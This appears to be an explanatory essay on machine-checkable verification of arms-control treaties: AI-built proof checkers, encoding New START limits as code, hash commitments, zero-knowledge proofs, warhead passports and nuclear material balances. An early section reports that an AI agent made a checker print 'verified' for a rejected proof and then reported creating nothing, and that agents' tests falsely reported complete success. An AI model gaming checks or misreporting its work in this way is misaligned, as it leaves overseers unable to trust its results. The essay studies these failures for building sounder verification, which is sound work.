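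The fast checkers were verified with Verus, which turns claims about a program into logical queries and accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. The proofs about the checkers therefore relied on the kind of solver whose answers the checkers were meant to check. So the agents modified z3 to supply a certificate with each answer and then checked those certificates. All 3,726 queries, from 20 Rust packages, passed. The reference checkers do not depend on Verus, so the argument is not circular. But the packages were the three fast checkers and 17 small examples from Philipp and his agents, so the result does not predict how well the method would work on other people's code.

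Comparing the new checkers with established tools exposed errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker accepted a bare claim of contradiction with no steps to support it. Another read a number with a leading zero in base eight and wrongly found a contradiction. A solver called Sundance ignored some commands in its input file and produced a valid proof about a different problem. A treaty checker therefore has to read the agreed record itself rather than rely on the generator's version of it.

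The agents' own tests were poor evidence of correctness. One program was supposed to confirm that the queries sent to z3 matched the conditions Verus needed to prove. Its specification failed four of six reviews, although the program had reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer constructed a case in which two trusted components interpreted the same symbol differently, and the system certified a false claim.

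Philipp also planted 61 defects, and 14 got through before he had finished closing the gaps. The checkers rejected every false certificate, and all the gaps were in the ordinary code and procedures around the checkers. For example, agents could change a frozen specification by an indirect route, and a test that checked nothing still counted. The most serious defect made a checker print "verified" for a proof it had just rejected. An agent had written that change in an earlier trial and then reported that it had created nothing. The repaired system stopped all 61 defects, but Philipp had designed the repairs with those defects in mind.

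Philipp points out that even a correct soundness proof would not rule out all sabotage. Without ever accepting a false claim, a checker could secretly copy its input to an extra output or reject valid certificates under some hidden condition. In arms control, copying the input would reveal the host's secrets, and rejecting valid certificates could make an honest host look guilty. A treaty's specification would therefore have to forbid extra outputs and require the checker to accept every valid certificate.

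### How small the trusted part is

Philipp counted the lines of code, which makes it possible to test the idea of a "small" checker against a real case.

| Part of Philipp's system | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification for hinted refutations, like the one about two silos | 26 |
| The same specification, restated for the fast checker | 276 |
| Fast checker for these refutations, including its proofs | 7,677 |
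| Specifications for all formats, in both versions, which people review | 5,084 |
| Trusted code for reading files and printing verdicts, all formats | 8,458 |
| All Isabelle theories and fast checkers that the agents wrote | 131,898 |

If a treaty used only hinted refutations and the slow reference checker, the experts would have to read the 26-line specification and 324 lines of supporting code. A few people could read and debate every line in a week. The line counts grow quickly with richer formats, and no human has read the 8,458 lines in the table's fifth row, although Philipp's agents tested them heavily.

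The checker also depends on the Isabelle kernel, the compilers, the operating system and the processor. Philipp lists the kernel and compilers as trusted and does not consider attacks on the operating system or hardware. Two rival states could not ignore such attacks on a shared device. Kowitt and colleagues note that the features of a modern chip are too fine for X-ray imaging to resolve, so inspectors cannot confirm that the chip contains nothing extra.

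By contrast, people understand the 6502 device's hardware down to the last transistor, but its processor can address only 65,536 bytes at once, and the largest refutation in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes. A short refutation might fit on such a machine, but for a long one the states have to accept modern hardware that neither can fully inspect.

### One checker from each state

The two governments can reduce the risk from hidden hardware flaws by using separate hardware. They agree on a specification and a certificate format, and each then writes its own checker, compiles it with its own compiler and runs it on its own chips. A claim counts only if both checkers accept the certificate, so a state can't benefit from a hidden flaw in its own processor unless the other state's checker wrongly accepts the same certificate. If the certificate contains secrets, both checkers have to run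 on the host's premises, which brings back the problems of certifying equipment.

Before the treaty takes effect, the states could run both programs on a large set of valid and deliberately broken certificates. In such a trial, Philipp's two checkers for hinted refutations agreed on all 14,555 cases, including about 3,200 that they had to reject. The trial also exposed six differences in how the checkers read files, and the agents then wrote a single grammar for both.

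If both states' checkers must accept a certificate, each state has a veto, because it could build a checker that rejects inconvenient certificates. Hinted refutations would make such rigging hard to hide. A checker that rejects a proof has to identify the line where it fails, and experts can work through that line by hand, as with the crane log and the two silos. A treaty could require this hand check whenever the checkers disagree.

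The harder problem is a mistake that both checkers make. If each wrongly accepted one false certificate in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. But a 1986 experiment that Philipp cites found that programmers who work separately often make mistakes on the same difficult cases. His own agents nearly all ran on the same model, and he warns that their specifications, file readers and reviews could share its blind spots. Two rival states would probably use different models, which should help, but those models will have been trained on much of the same public text. The states might also use the same open-source compiler without thinking about it.

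Both checkers would inherit any error in the specification. If both followed it faithfully, they would agree, so comparing their results would not reveal the error. Philipp's project found errors even in the published standard for solver input. One definition has a misplaced bracket, and another, read literally, gives different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs.

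## Turning treaty obligations into rules a program can check

The standard for solver input had a misplaced bracket even though specialists wrote it for computers. Diplomats write treaties for other diplomats, often in several languages, so before a program can check compliance, someone has to turn each obligation into a predicate, a rule that is true or false for a given set of data. The *New START Treaty* has expired, but it is good to practise on because its central obligation is to stay within numerical limits.

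### From clause to predicate

The drafters first choose which objects to count. New START covers long-range missiles on land and on submarines, their launchers, and heavy bombers.

The rules define each term precisely enough that the program never has to guess. If a state stores a missile in stages, the first stage counts as the missile. A launch canister counts as holding a missile from the moment it first leaves the plant that loaded it. A silo counts from the moment workers first install and close its door.

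The third step is to state the counting rule. A deployed missile counts as one warhead for each of its reentry vehicles, the cones that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere. A deployed heavy bomber counts as one warhead, whatever it carries. The fourth step is to state the limits, which applied only from February 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force. The fifth is to list the exceptions. For example, a canister with a training model inside does not count, and neither does a launcher that its owner has made incapable of firing a missile.

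From then on, a state kept within the limits if all three of these statements were true:

- Deployed missiles + deployed heavy bombers ≤ 700
- Warheads on deployed missiles + deployed heavy bombers ≤ 1,550
- All missile launchers + all heavy bombers, deployed or not ≤ 800

Here is an invented data exchange to try them on.

| | Deployed | Warheads on board each | Warheads counted | Launchers or bombers not deployed | Room on each for |
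|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 1 | 400 | 50 | 3 |
| Submarine missiles | 216 | 5 | 1,080 | 40 | 8 |
| Heavy bombers | 60 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 676 | | 1,540 | 100 | |

The three totals are 676, 1,540 and 776, so the state passes. It could now load 16 weapons onto each of its 60 bombers and have 2,440 weapons ready for use, and the count would still be 1,540. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule. The rule had a practical reason, since bombers normally stand empty and counting the weapons on board would usually give zero.

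The missiles in the table have room for another 1,448 warheads. Loading more than ten of those warheads would break the treaty. But New START does not limit warheads in storage, so the state could keep all 1,448 in a depot and pass every check until it loaded them.

A worse fault is that an empty record passes the predicate, because zero is less than 700, 1,550 and 800. This could easily have mattered, because Russia stopped supplying its data in 2023, and the US State Department (2025) could give no Russian totals in its report on 2024. The predicate needs another condition, such as that the record has a current entry for every declared base. If an entry is missing, the program should return no verdict.

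### Languages for writing law as code

Laws tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) built this pattern into Catala, a programming language for statutes. Suppose a treaty counts every launcher at a declared base as one, with two exceptions: a launcher under conversion counts as zero, and a launcher in a repair yard counts as one even if it is not at a base. An ordinary launcher at its base counts as one under the general rule. A launcher under conversion in a repair yard meets both exceptions, so the program reports a conflict. No rule applies to a launcher on a train, so the program returns an empty result.

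*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains that a conflict points to an ambiguity in the law and an empty result points to a gap. Negotiators would want to find both before they sign. Translating the French family benefits rules into Catala exposed a bug in the official software. Merigoux and colleagues also proved the core steps of Catala's compiler correct, which helps because the compiler is part of the trusted base.

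LegalRuleML is a format for marking up legal rules that the industry consortium OASIS adopted as a standard in 2021. It links each obligation, permission or exception to the passage it came from, and it can record different interpretations of the same passage. By contrast, *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) points out that writing a rule in Catala commits the author to a single interpretation. Delegations could use LegalRuleML during negotiations to track the passages they still interpret differently, then write the agreed rule in Catala.

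### Degree, definition and intent

In 2021 the American and Russian governments agreed that the limit was 800 but disagreed about whether the United States was below it. Russia said the American total was 101 over the limit, according to The Day's *Russia accuses U.S. of violating nuclear pact ahead of summit*. Russia was still counting 56 submarine launchers, 41 B-52 bombers and four silos that the United States had removed from its count.

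The US Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missile and bolting the covers shut. Russia objected that crews could undo these changes. The Americans replied that the treaty required a launcher to be incapable of firing a missile but did not require the change to be permanent.

Both had a point, because "incapable" is a matter of degree. With enough time and money, a navy can reverse almost any conversion. A program could apply a rule such as "restoring the launcher would take at least 60 days", but the two sides would have to agree on the 60-day threshold and then on an estimate of the restoration time for each design. The treaty also required that the other party be able to confirm the result, and a program cannot tell from measurements of a launch tube whether a rival's inspectors are satisfied. Years of talks did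 not settle the dispute. In 2023, the year Russia suspended the treaty, it was still accusing the United States of "material breach", according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion but does not define one. American negotiators thought a definition would cause more trouble than it saved. Weapons laboratories use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, and if the chain reaction dies out by itself, the nuclear powers regard the experiment as legal. There is a continuous range between such an experiment and a bomb, including tests that release less nuclear energy than a few kilograms of TNT. The United States holds that the treaty bans any self-sustaining chain reaction, and it has accused Russia of following a looser standard. A program could apply either standard to good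 data from inside the experiment, but someone would first have to decide which standard to use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to turn into rules a program can check because it defines chemical weapons partly by intent. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol is used to make both some inks and mustard gas. Two ink factories could hold the same number of drums of it and keep identical records, yet one might be breaking the treaty because its managers intend to make mustard gas. A program can check whether the number of drums fits the factory's ink orders, which is useful evidence, but it has no data on what the managers intend.

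Domestic law has many vague terms, and courts make them more exact over time. Heydari and Leowald use the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. If a court has ruled that a moped counts as a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, later courts have to treat a motor scooter the same way. The ruling turns the vague term into a fixed rule for that group of cases, which a program can apply. This works much less well between rival states. New START sent disputes to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which could settle them only if both governments agreed, so a state that benefited from a vague term could block any attempt to clarify it.

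### How well AI translates legal text

Translating law into code by hand is slow, though estimates vary a lot. For *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), one researcher put 332 provisions into Python in two weeks, at about five minutes a paragraph. Lorenzo and colleagues write that a section of French tax law takes hours to translate, and the tax code has about 3,500 pages.

In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced Catala code with valid syntax 88.8% of the time. Heydari and Leowald cite the figure as evidence that AI translation is feasible, but valid syntax means only that the code is well formed. In one example, another model translated a housing-benefit rule that applied until the end of September 2023 into code that applied it until the end of December, an error that a syntax check would not catch.

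People miss such errors too. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which a language model translated four statements into code. The researchers accepted three wrong translations as correct and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. In one translation, the code measured the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station along the Earth's surface, ignoring altitude. Another contained a check that returned true without testing anything, much as an empty record passes the New START limits.

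Some errors come from assumptions that the model adds without basis in the text. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models often reached the expected answer to a legal question by adding such assumptions, but a strict solver could not reach it because the formal version lacked a necessary step. It identifies translation into formal rules as the main bottleneck. Having a second AI model check the translation is an imperfect safeguard. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether formal versions were faithful to their originals. Researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had missed a subtle error in six, such as one term swapped for another.

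All the models named here are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. In arms control, though, a state may want a model to make mistakes, and a more capable model would be better at hiding them.

A treaty has few rules and a lot of data, so it is practical to translate the rules carefully. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), the strongest setup used existing formal versions of the statutes. States could likewise write formal versions of the treaty rules once, with as much human review as they liked, and use the models only for the daily records.

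### A valid proof of the wrong rule

Suppose a translator translates New START's bomber clause as "count one warhead for each deployed bomber that has weapons on board". The bombers in the invented exchange are empty, so the count drops from 1,540 to 1,480. The host state can then put 70 more warheads on its missiles, and the program will report exactly 1,550. The correct total is 1,610, which is 60 over the limit, but the certificate is valid and both states' checkers accept it.

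In Gabbay's proposed scheme, each certificate identifies the formal rule and the version of the compiler that processed it. This prevents anyone from quietly substituting another rule later, but it does not help if the rule was wrong from the start.

The obvious precaution is to draft the code jointly. Catala's designers have lawyers and programmers work in pairs, and a treaty would need such a pair from each side. New START had equally authoritative English and Russian texts, so the code would in effect be a third. The treaty would have to specify which version prevails if they differ. Giving the code priority would make its bugs legally binding, while giving the prose priority would let a state that dislikes a certificate reopen the matter by disputing the treaty's wording.

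The two sides could also agree in advance on the right answers for a set of invented records. For example, a total of 1,550 warheads should pass and a total of 1,551 should fail, an empty bomber should count as one warhead, and records that leave out a base should produce no verdict. The empty-bomber test would have exposed the faulty bomber clause. But tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Heydari and Leowald therefore add general properties, such as that a legal deadline never falls before the event that triggers it, and use a solver to search all possible inputs for one that breaks a property. For New START, one property is that adding a warhead to a deployed missile never lowers the count.

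The same method can compare two translations. Each state writes its own version of the rules, and a solver looks for any record on which they give different verdicts. For the two versions of the bomber clause, it might find a record with 1,550 warheads on missiles and one empty bomber, which fails under the correct version and passes under the faulty one. That record gives the negotiators a specific case to argue about. If no such record exists, the solver can supply a refutation, like the one about the two silos, and both states can check it. Heydari and Leowald would accept a bare "unsatisfiable" from the solver z3, but Philipp found that z3 sometimes gives this answer wrongly, which is a good reason to insist on the refutation. No method can decide for every possible pair of programs whether they are equivalent, but New START's limits suit this one because they only add and compare whole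 numbers.

Comparing versions catches errors. Heydari and Leowald cite work outside the law that reached 99% soundness by having language models formalise the same text several times and cross-checking the results. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model formalise rules from two Texas legal codes, translate them back into English and formalise them again. They then tested whether the two formal versions of each rule were equivalent. Even after attempts at repair, the rules that failed the test had drifted from the original meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. Passing is a good sign, but some rules that pass may still be wrong, because a solver will also find two versions equivalent if they contain the same mistake.

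### How exact a treaty should be

Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". An exact rule prevents many disputes and lets negotiators work out which data they will need. The 1991 START treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads on board (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). The older rule was cruder but easier to check from a distance. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control experts, judged that without inspections each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly reliably, but would become less sure about warheads.

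But exact rules also let a state work out the most it can do without violating them. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that, because of the bomber rule, the treaty might not force either side to reduce its deployed warheads. A generator that can search for proofs can also search for the largest arsenal the rules allow, so exact rules will probably become easier to exploit.

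Vaguer duties can cover what the drafters did not foresee. Under New START, a state that realised its actions might look ambiguous had to take steps to reassure the other side, for example by giving notice in advance. Either side could also bring a new kind of weapon before the commission. No one could have listed every ambiguous situation or every future weapon in advance. But when duties are vague, a commission may argue for years, as it did over the 56 submarine launchers, while each side plans for the worst.

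The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both exact rules and a purpose test. The exact rules apply to lists of chemicals, and a program could check some of them, such as the limit of one tonne per state for all the chemicals on the strictest list combined. The lists did not include the Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the purpose test already made it a chemical weapon. Member states added the Novichoks to the strictest list the following year.

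## Sealed declarations and proofs that keep secrets

A program can check whether a state obeys New START's limits only if it can read the state's records, but a full record of the state's warheads would also give a rival a list of targets. Cryptography lets the host state commit to the record now and reveal its contents later, a piece at a time. The state can also prove that the record obeys a rule without revealing any of it.

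### Fixing a record without showing it

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, an American standard, produces 256-bit hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown file or to find two files with the same hash. Finding two such files by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts.

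A state that publishes the hash of its declaration can't swap in another declaration later. But a hash alone doesn't hide short entries well. If the state publishes the hash of "Silo 17: full", an inspector can hash both "Silo 17: full" and "Silo 17: empty" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the state adds a long random number to the entry before hashing it and keeps the number secret until it reveals the entry. The result is a proper commitment, which hides the data and binds the state to it.

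If the state published a single hash of the whole declaration, it would have to reveal every entry to prove any one of them. A Merkle tree lets it reveal one entry at a time. For four sites, the state hashes each entry with its random number. It then hashes the results for sites 1 and 2 together, does the same for sites 3 and 4, and hashes those two values into one, called the root. It publishes only the root. To open site 4, it gives the inspector that entry and its random number, the hash of site 3, and the joint hash of sites 1 and 2. The inspector recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. Doubling the number of sites adds only one hash to each opening.

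### An escrow for North Korea

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, applied this to the long deadlock over declaring North Korea's nuclear and missile sites. The United States wanted a complete declaration. For North Korea, that meant handing over a target list that the Americans would still have if the talks collapsed.

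The scheme lays a grid over North Korea, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. The grid covers six degrees by seven, which gives 360 × 420 = 151,200 points, each roughly a mile from the next. Numbers up to 360 or 420 need nine binary digits each, so every point has an 18-digit binary address. An inspector finds a point's entry in the tree by following its address, turning left or right at each digit. Every point gets an entry, including the empty ones, although only 100 to 200 points would probably contain a site. North Korea publishes the root, a 256-bit value that its diplomats could bring to the talks on a piece of paper.

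Opening one point takes one neighbouring hash from each of the tree's 18 levels. At 32 bytes each, the hashes come to 576 bytes, plus the entry and its random number. The random numbers are important because nearly every entry reads "no site". Without them, an inspector could calculate in advance the hash of any empty stretch of the grid. The 18 hashes cover areas ranging from one adjacent point to half the tree, so a single opening would show which of these areas were empty. With a fresh random number in each entry, the opening reveals nothing about any other point.

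Each entry also has an outer layer, which gives the site's type, coordinates and status, along with the hash of an inner message that lists warheads, missiles and nuclear material. North Korea could reveal the inner message much later, perhaps just before an inspection. Each entry contains a random number supplied by the other side, which proves that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving it.

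The plan assumes a freeze, in which North Korea agrees not to move weapons between sites. It then opens sites one after another, and inspectors compare each entry with what they find. If the Americans suspect some other place, they give its coordinates and North Korea opens that point. If the entry lists a site, an inspection can wait. If it reads "no site", a special inspection has to follow. (Asking also tells North Korea something about what American intelligence has noticed.)

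A commitment binds a country to its declaration whether the declaration is true or false. If North Korea left out a missile base, the commitment for that point would still open correctly as "no site", and only an inspection could expose the lie. The escrow does force North Korea to decide what to declare before it knows which places the Americans will ask about. Philippe, Glaser and Felten argue that the risk of exposure would make a complete declaration the better choice. That depends on North Korea admitting the special inspectors, which a hash cannot ensure.

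Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, suggest that nuclear powers commit to records of their arsenals by sealing them early, without waiting for a treaty. If Russia or the United States did so now, with no limits in force, it could later use the records to show the history of a particular warhead.

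### Proving a statement about hidden data

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim about a sealed entry is true without opening the entry. Suppose the host state wants to show that it knows the factors of 8,633 without revealing them. *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that uses square roots. Both sides do arithmetic in which they keep only the remainder after dividing by 8,633. Anyone who knows the factors can easily find square roots in this arithmetic. With a large number in place of 8,633, finding them without the factors is very hard.

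1. The inspector picks 100, squares it and sends the remainder, 1,367.
2. The host uses the factors to find a square root of 1,367, say 100. It then picks a secret random number, say 50, and sends back its square, 2,500, and the remainder of 2,500 × 1,367, which is 7,465.
3. The inspector checks that multiplication and asks for a square root of either 2,500 or 7,465.
4. The host answers 50 or 5,000, and the inspector squares the answer to check it.

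A host that didn't know the factors could prepare one of the two answers but not both, so it would have a 50% chance of failing each round. Its chance of passing 20 rounds would be less than one in a million. The inspector sees either a random number or a root masked by one, and neither helps the inspector find the factors.

Treaty partners would rather exchange a file than go through 20 rounds for every claim. Systems called zk-SNARKs produce a single short proof that anyone can check later. The treaty rule must first be translated into equations, and Gabbay gives a compact way to do this. Zero stands for true, and any positive number stands for false. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)², which is zero only when they are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of terms that are never negative is zero only if every term is. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor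 is.

Take the rule that a warhead stays where it is unless the record shows a transport. In other words, the new location equals the old one, or the operation is a transport. If 7 is the code for transport, the rule becomes

(new location − old location)² × (operation − 7)² = 0.

A warhead that moves from site 12 to site 15 under code 7 gives 9 × 0 = 0, which passes. If the record instead shows code 4, for maintenance, the result is 9 × 9 = 81, which fails. The sum of this expression over all entries is zero only if every entry obeys the rule.

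The proof system then encodes the hidden entries in polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + x + 5, so that the entries obey the rules only if a certain equation between polynomials holds for every x. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so a test at one random point from an enormous range will almost certainly expose a false equation. The checker performs the test on disguised values, so it never sees the entries.

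The hidden data can include a certificate. A host state could run its AI model on secret crane logs, obtain a refutation like the one about the two silos, and then prove in zero knowledge that the agreed checker would accept it. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) develops a similar idea for system designs. The owner commits to a hidden model of a system and proves that the model has a stated property. The paper also warns against confusing the soundness of the method that certifies the property with the soundness of the cryptography that hides the model. The method may be unsound even if the cryptography is flawless, so a treaty's trusted base has to include both.

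### A passport for every warhead

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) contains the most complete design for a treaty. Each warhead has a passport, which is a chain of entries with a new one added whenever something happens to the warhead. An entry records the time, place, status, operation and people responsible, and identifies the warhead's second stage and the parts that crews replace regularly, such as tritium bottles and batteries. Each entry contains the commitment to the previous one, so altering an old entry would break every later link. For each new entry, the warhead's owner sends the other country a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof that the step from the previous entry obeys the rules.

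The rules came out of long discussions with recently retired officials of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency who had worked with the American and Russian warhead databases. Under these rules, time must move forward from one entry to the next, two different people must take part in any handover, the first entry after a change of custodian must be an inventory, and a journey between two sites must take a plausible time. The passports and rules are invented because the real ones are secret, but the officials helped to make them realistic. The project team demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

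Neither government trusts the other's hash functions, so the system computes every hash with both SHA-256 and Russia's GOST function and puts the results side by side. A cheat would have to defeat both functions at once to change a sealed entry unnoticed. The arrangement does not improve secrecy, because a flaw in either function could let a rival recover the data. Philippe, Glaser and Felten had recommended more complex combinations, which keep each security property as long as at least one function has it.

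The double hashing is one reason the rules take about 23 million equations to express. On a rented machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, preparing the data took about four and a half minutes and making the proof took almost 33 minutes. Checking it took 23 milliseconds, and the proof was 384 bytes long. At these speeds, the owner would need about 260 such machines running day and night to handle 10,000 entries a day, the example Perry and Zhukov use. The other country could check a day's proofs on one machine in under four minutes. A hash function designed for such proofs would need less than a hundredth as many equations, but both governments would have to accept a function that neither has made its standard.

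An ordinary program generates these proofs, so the scheme doesn't need AI for them. At agreed intervals, each country picks some of the other's entries, at random if it likes, and asks to see certain fields. Suppose Russia asks for the operation, the location and the link to the previous entry, and learns that the United States serviced a warhead at the Pantex plant in Texas. Russia also learns which earlier entry belongs to the same warhead. Because the warhead could not have moved without a transport entry, Russia can infer that it was already at Pantex when that earlier entry was made. A rival could, however, use AI to combine many such clues with satellite images, so negotiators would have to limit the challenges with that in mind.

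Some lawful events break the rules that the program checks. In an example from Perry and Zhukov, Russia sends a warhead by rail from Trekhgorny in the Urals to Komsomolsk-na-Amure in the far east, a journey that must take between 72 and 80 hours. A blizzard delays the train by 24 hours. Russia can't produce the usual proof because the entry breaks the rule. Instead, it marks the entry as an exception, opens the field that gives the reason, and proves only that it has declared an exception. The program reliably detects that something unusual happened, but American officials must decide whether to accept the explanation or send the case to a joint commission. The other side can also count the exceptions, so a state that declared too many would attract attention.

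Each proof covers only one entry and the one before it, so checking a limit on the total, like New START's 1,550 warheads, would require a further proof over all the passports. The passports are also only as accurate as the databases behind them. Perry and Zhukov argue that both governments have to keep these databases accurate for their own use, since an error could mean losing track of a warhead, and that spies or satellites might expose a fake second set of records. This argument is good against careless records but weaker against a small reserve of warheads that never received passports. Perry and Zhukov expect inspections to remain necessary.

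### What could break the seals

Perry and Zhukov use a proof system called Groth16, which needs a one-time setup. The setup generates public parameters from secret random numbers, including the point at which the checker tests the polynomial equation. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge a proof of a false statement that the checker would accept. So neither country can let the other run the setup alone.

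The usual remedy is a joint setup, where each side contributes its own random numbers and then destroys them. A forger would need both shares, so a government that has destroyed its own share is safe from the other's forgeries. An ally that relied on the proofs would have to trust that at least one of the two governments had destroyed its share. Groth16's parameters also fit only one set of rules, so amending the treaty would mean repeating the setup. As Gabbay points out, a certificate can't prove that anyone managed the parameters properly. Proof systems built only from hash functions avoid the secret setup, but their proofs are much longer.

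A large enough quantum computer could also be used to forge Groth16 proofs, by solving the mathematical problem on which they rely. It would not expose the data behind old proofs, which Groth16 hides even from unlimited computing power. The hash commitments should also remain secure, because even with a quantum speedup, guessing a 256-bit random number would take about 2^128 steps. Since future proofs could be forged, a treaty meant to last 30 years should include a plan for replacing the proof system.

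Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Cryptographers expected for years that someone would break SHA-1, an older standard, and researchers eventually produced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash. No one has proved that today's functions are secure. The evidence for their security is that many people have tried and failed to break them, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis had the same kind of support until October 2026. If doubts arise about a function, states can reseal their old declarations with a stronger one, provided they do so before anyone can exploit the weakness.

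In the passport system, each country derives all its random padding from a single long-term key, and a spy might find it easier to steal that key. The spy could then work out the padding for every entry that country had ever sealed and start guessing the contents.

### Comparing warheads without recording their design

Even a perfect passport doesn't show that the object in a container is a warhead. An information barrier measures the secret design and then has to keep the measurement secret. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) proposed never recording the design, and explained the idea using marbles as an analogy.

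The host has two bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. It prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, it picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts them. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and the inspector counts those too. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, and the marbles already in the buckets hide what it was. A host that rigged one pair would have a one-in-ten chance of the inspector leaving that pair uncounted.

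The same three researchers worked this out for neutrons in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), and Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested it in a laboratory in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). A neutron beam passes through the object into tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Beforehand, the host secretly exposes the tubes to neutrons to create the negative of a genuine warhead's image. If the warhead would add 500 bubbles to a tube, the host preloads 700, and if it would add 900, the host preloads 300. After a genuine warhead is tested, every tube holds about 1,200 bubbles, as many as the beam would produce in fresh tubes with no object in the way, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

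A cheating host could prepare negatives that match fake warheads. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which set of tubes goes with which object, and one of the objects is a reference warhead that the inspector trusts. Suppose the host presents nine fakes and one genuine reference. The chance that every set goes with an object it was prepared to match is 10%. If a mismatch also has a 10% chance of passing, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, or 19%. A second independent round reduces this to less than 4%.

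In the experiment, arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes stood in for warheads. The genuine arrangement passed. Three fakes (one mirrored, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing) gave results that a genuine object would almost never produce by chance. A fourth fake, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine object would deviate as much as this fake did in about one test in 77, so inspectors would want to repeat the measurement.

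Marleau and colleagues, who reviewed the 2014 proposal at Sandia National Laboratories, liked the inspector's last-minute choice but saw serious problems. The method shows only that objects match, and a set of empty containers would match too. It therefore depends on the reference warhead, which someone has to authenticate and then guard between inspections. Failed tests can also leak secrets. If the object is slightly misaligned, its edges appear in the bubble counts, and if the beam never comes on, the tubes show the secret negative itself. Repeating a cryptographic proof to make it reliable takes little time, but each measurement here could take hours.

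Philippe, Goldston and colleagues would take the reference from a deployed missile, as with the templates for information barriers. They regard the leak as a possible deterrent, because a host that cheats risks exposing its own secrets. Deterrence does not protect an honest host whose beam is badly aligned. Marleau later developed his own zero-knowledge detector, CONFIDANTE, according to Research & Development World. At Princeton, Jeon, Gilson and colleagues were working on sharper images in *Superheated Droplet Detector Response to the Source System for Zero-Knowledge Verification* (2022), which would probably make exact alignment even more important.

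A rival design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sends X-rays through the warhead and then onto a foil whose composition only the host knows. Each measurement gives a single number. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, examined how much these numbers could reveal. From 1,030 simulated measurements with 1% noise, they reconstructed the layers of simple spheres modelled on a warhead. They left out the foil and assumed that the object was perfectly round with a known centre, so they did not break the scheme. Still, the result suggests that a treaty should limit how many measurements inspectors may take, since a scheme that is safe for a few measurements might reveal secrets after many.

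Kowitt and colleagues also put a uranium foil in front of their software-free neutron device. The inspectors don't know the foil's thickness, which is meant to keep them from working out the design from the few neutron counts they see. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combined the same general approach with deep learning, so interest in these methods extends beyond American laboratories.

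All these schemes leak a little information in practice, through noise, misalignment or repeated use. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) proposes measuring the leak by how much it adds to what an inspector already knows. Negotiators could use this measure to compare designs, but they would first have to agree on what a rival already knows about their warheads, which is also secret.

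## Nuclear material accounts as a checkable ledger

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, which flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid before it leaves as a powder. Inspectors can't count this plutonium one piece at a time, as they can warheads, so the operator has to weigh or sample it along the way. Because states without nuclear weapons already report these measurements to the IAEA, nuclear material accounts are probably the closest thing today to a treaty record that a program could check.

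### The material balance

The operator divides the plant into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. Usually once a year, staff also measure everything inside. The IAEA (2022), in its safeguards glossary, combines the figures into one equation for each area:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. "Shipments" here include waste and losses through radioactive decay. Suppose an area starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, sends out 7,950 kg and ends with 330 kg. According to the books, it should have 350 kg, so MUF is 20 kg.

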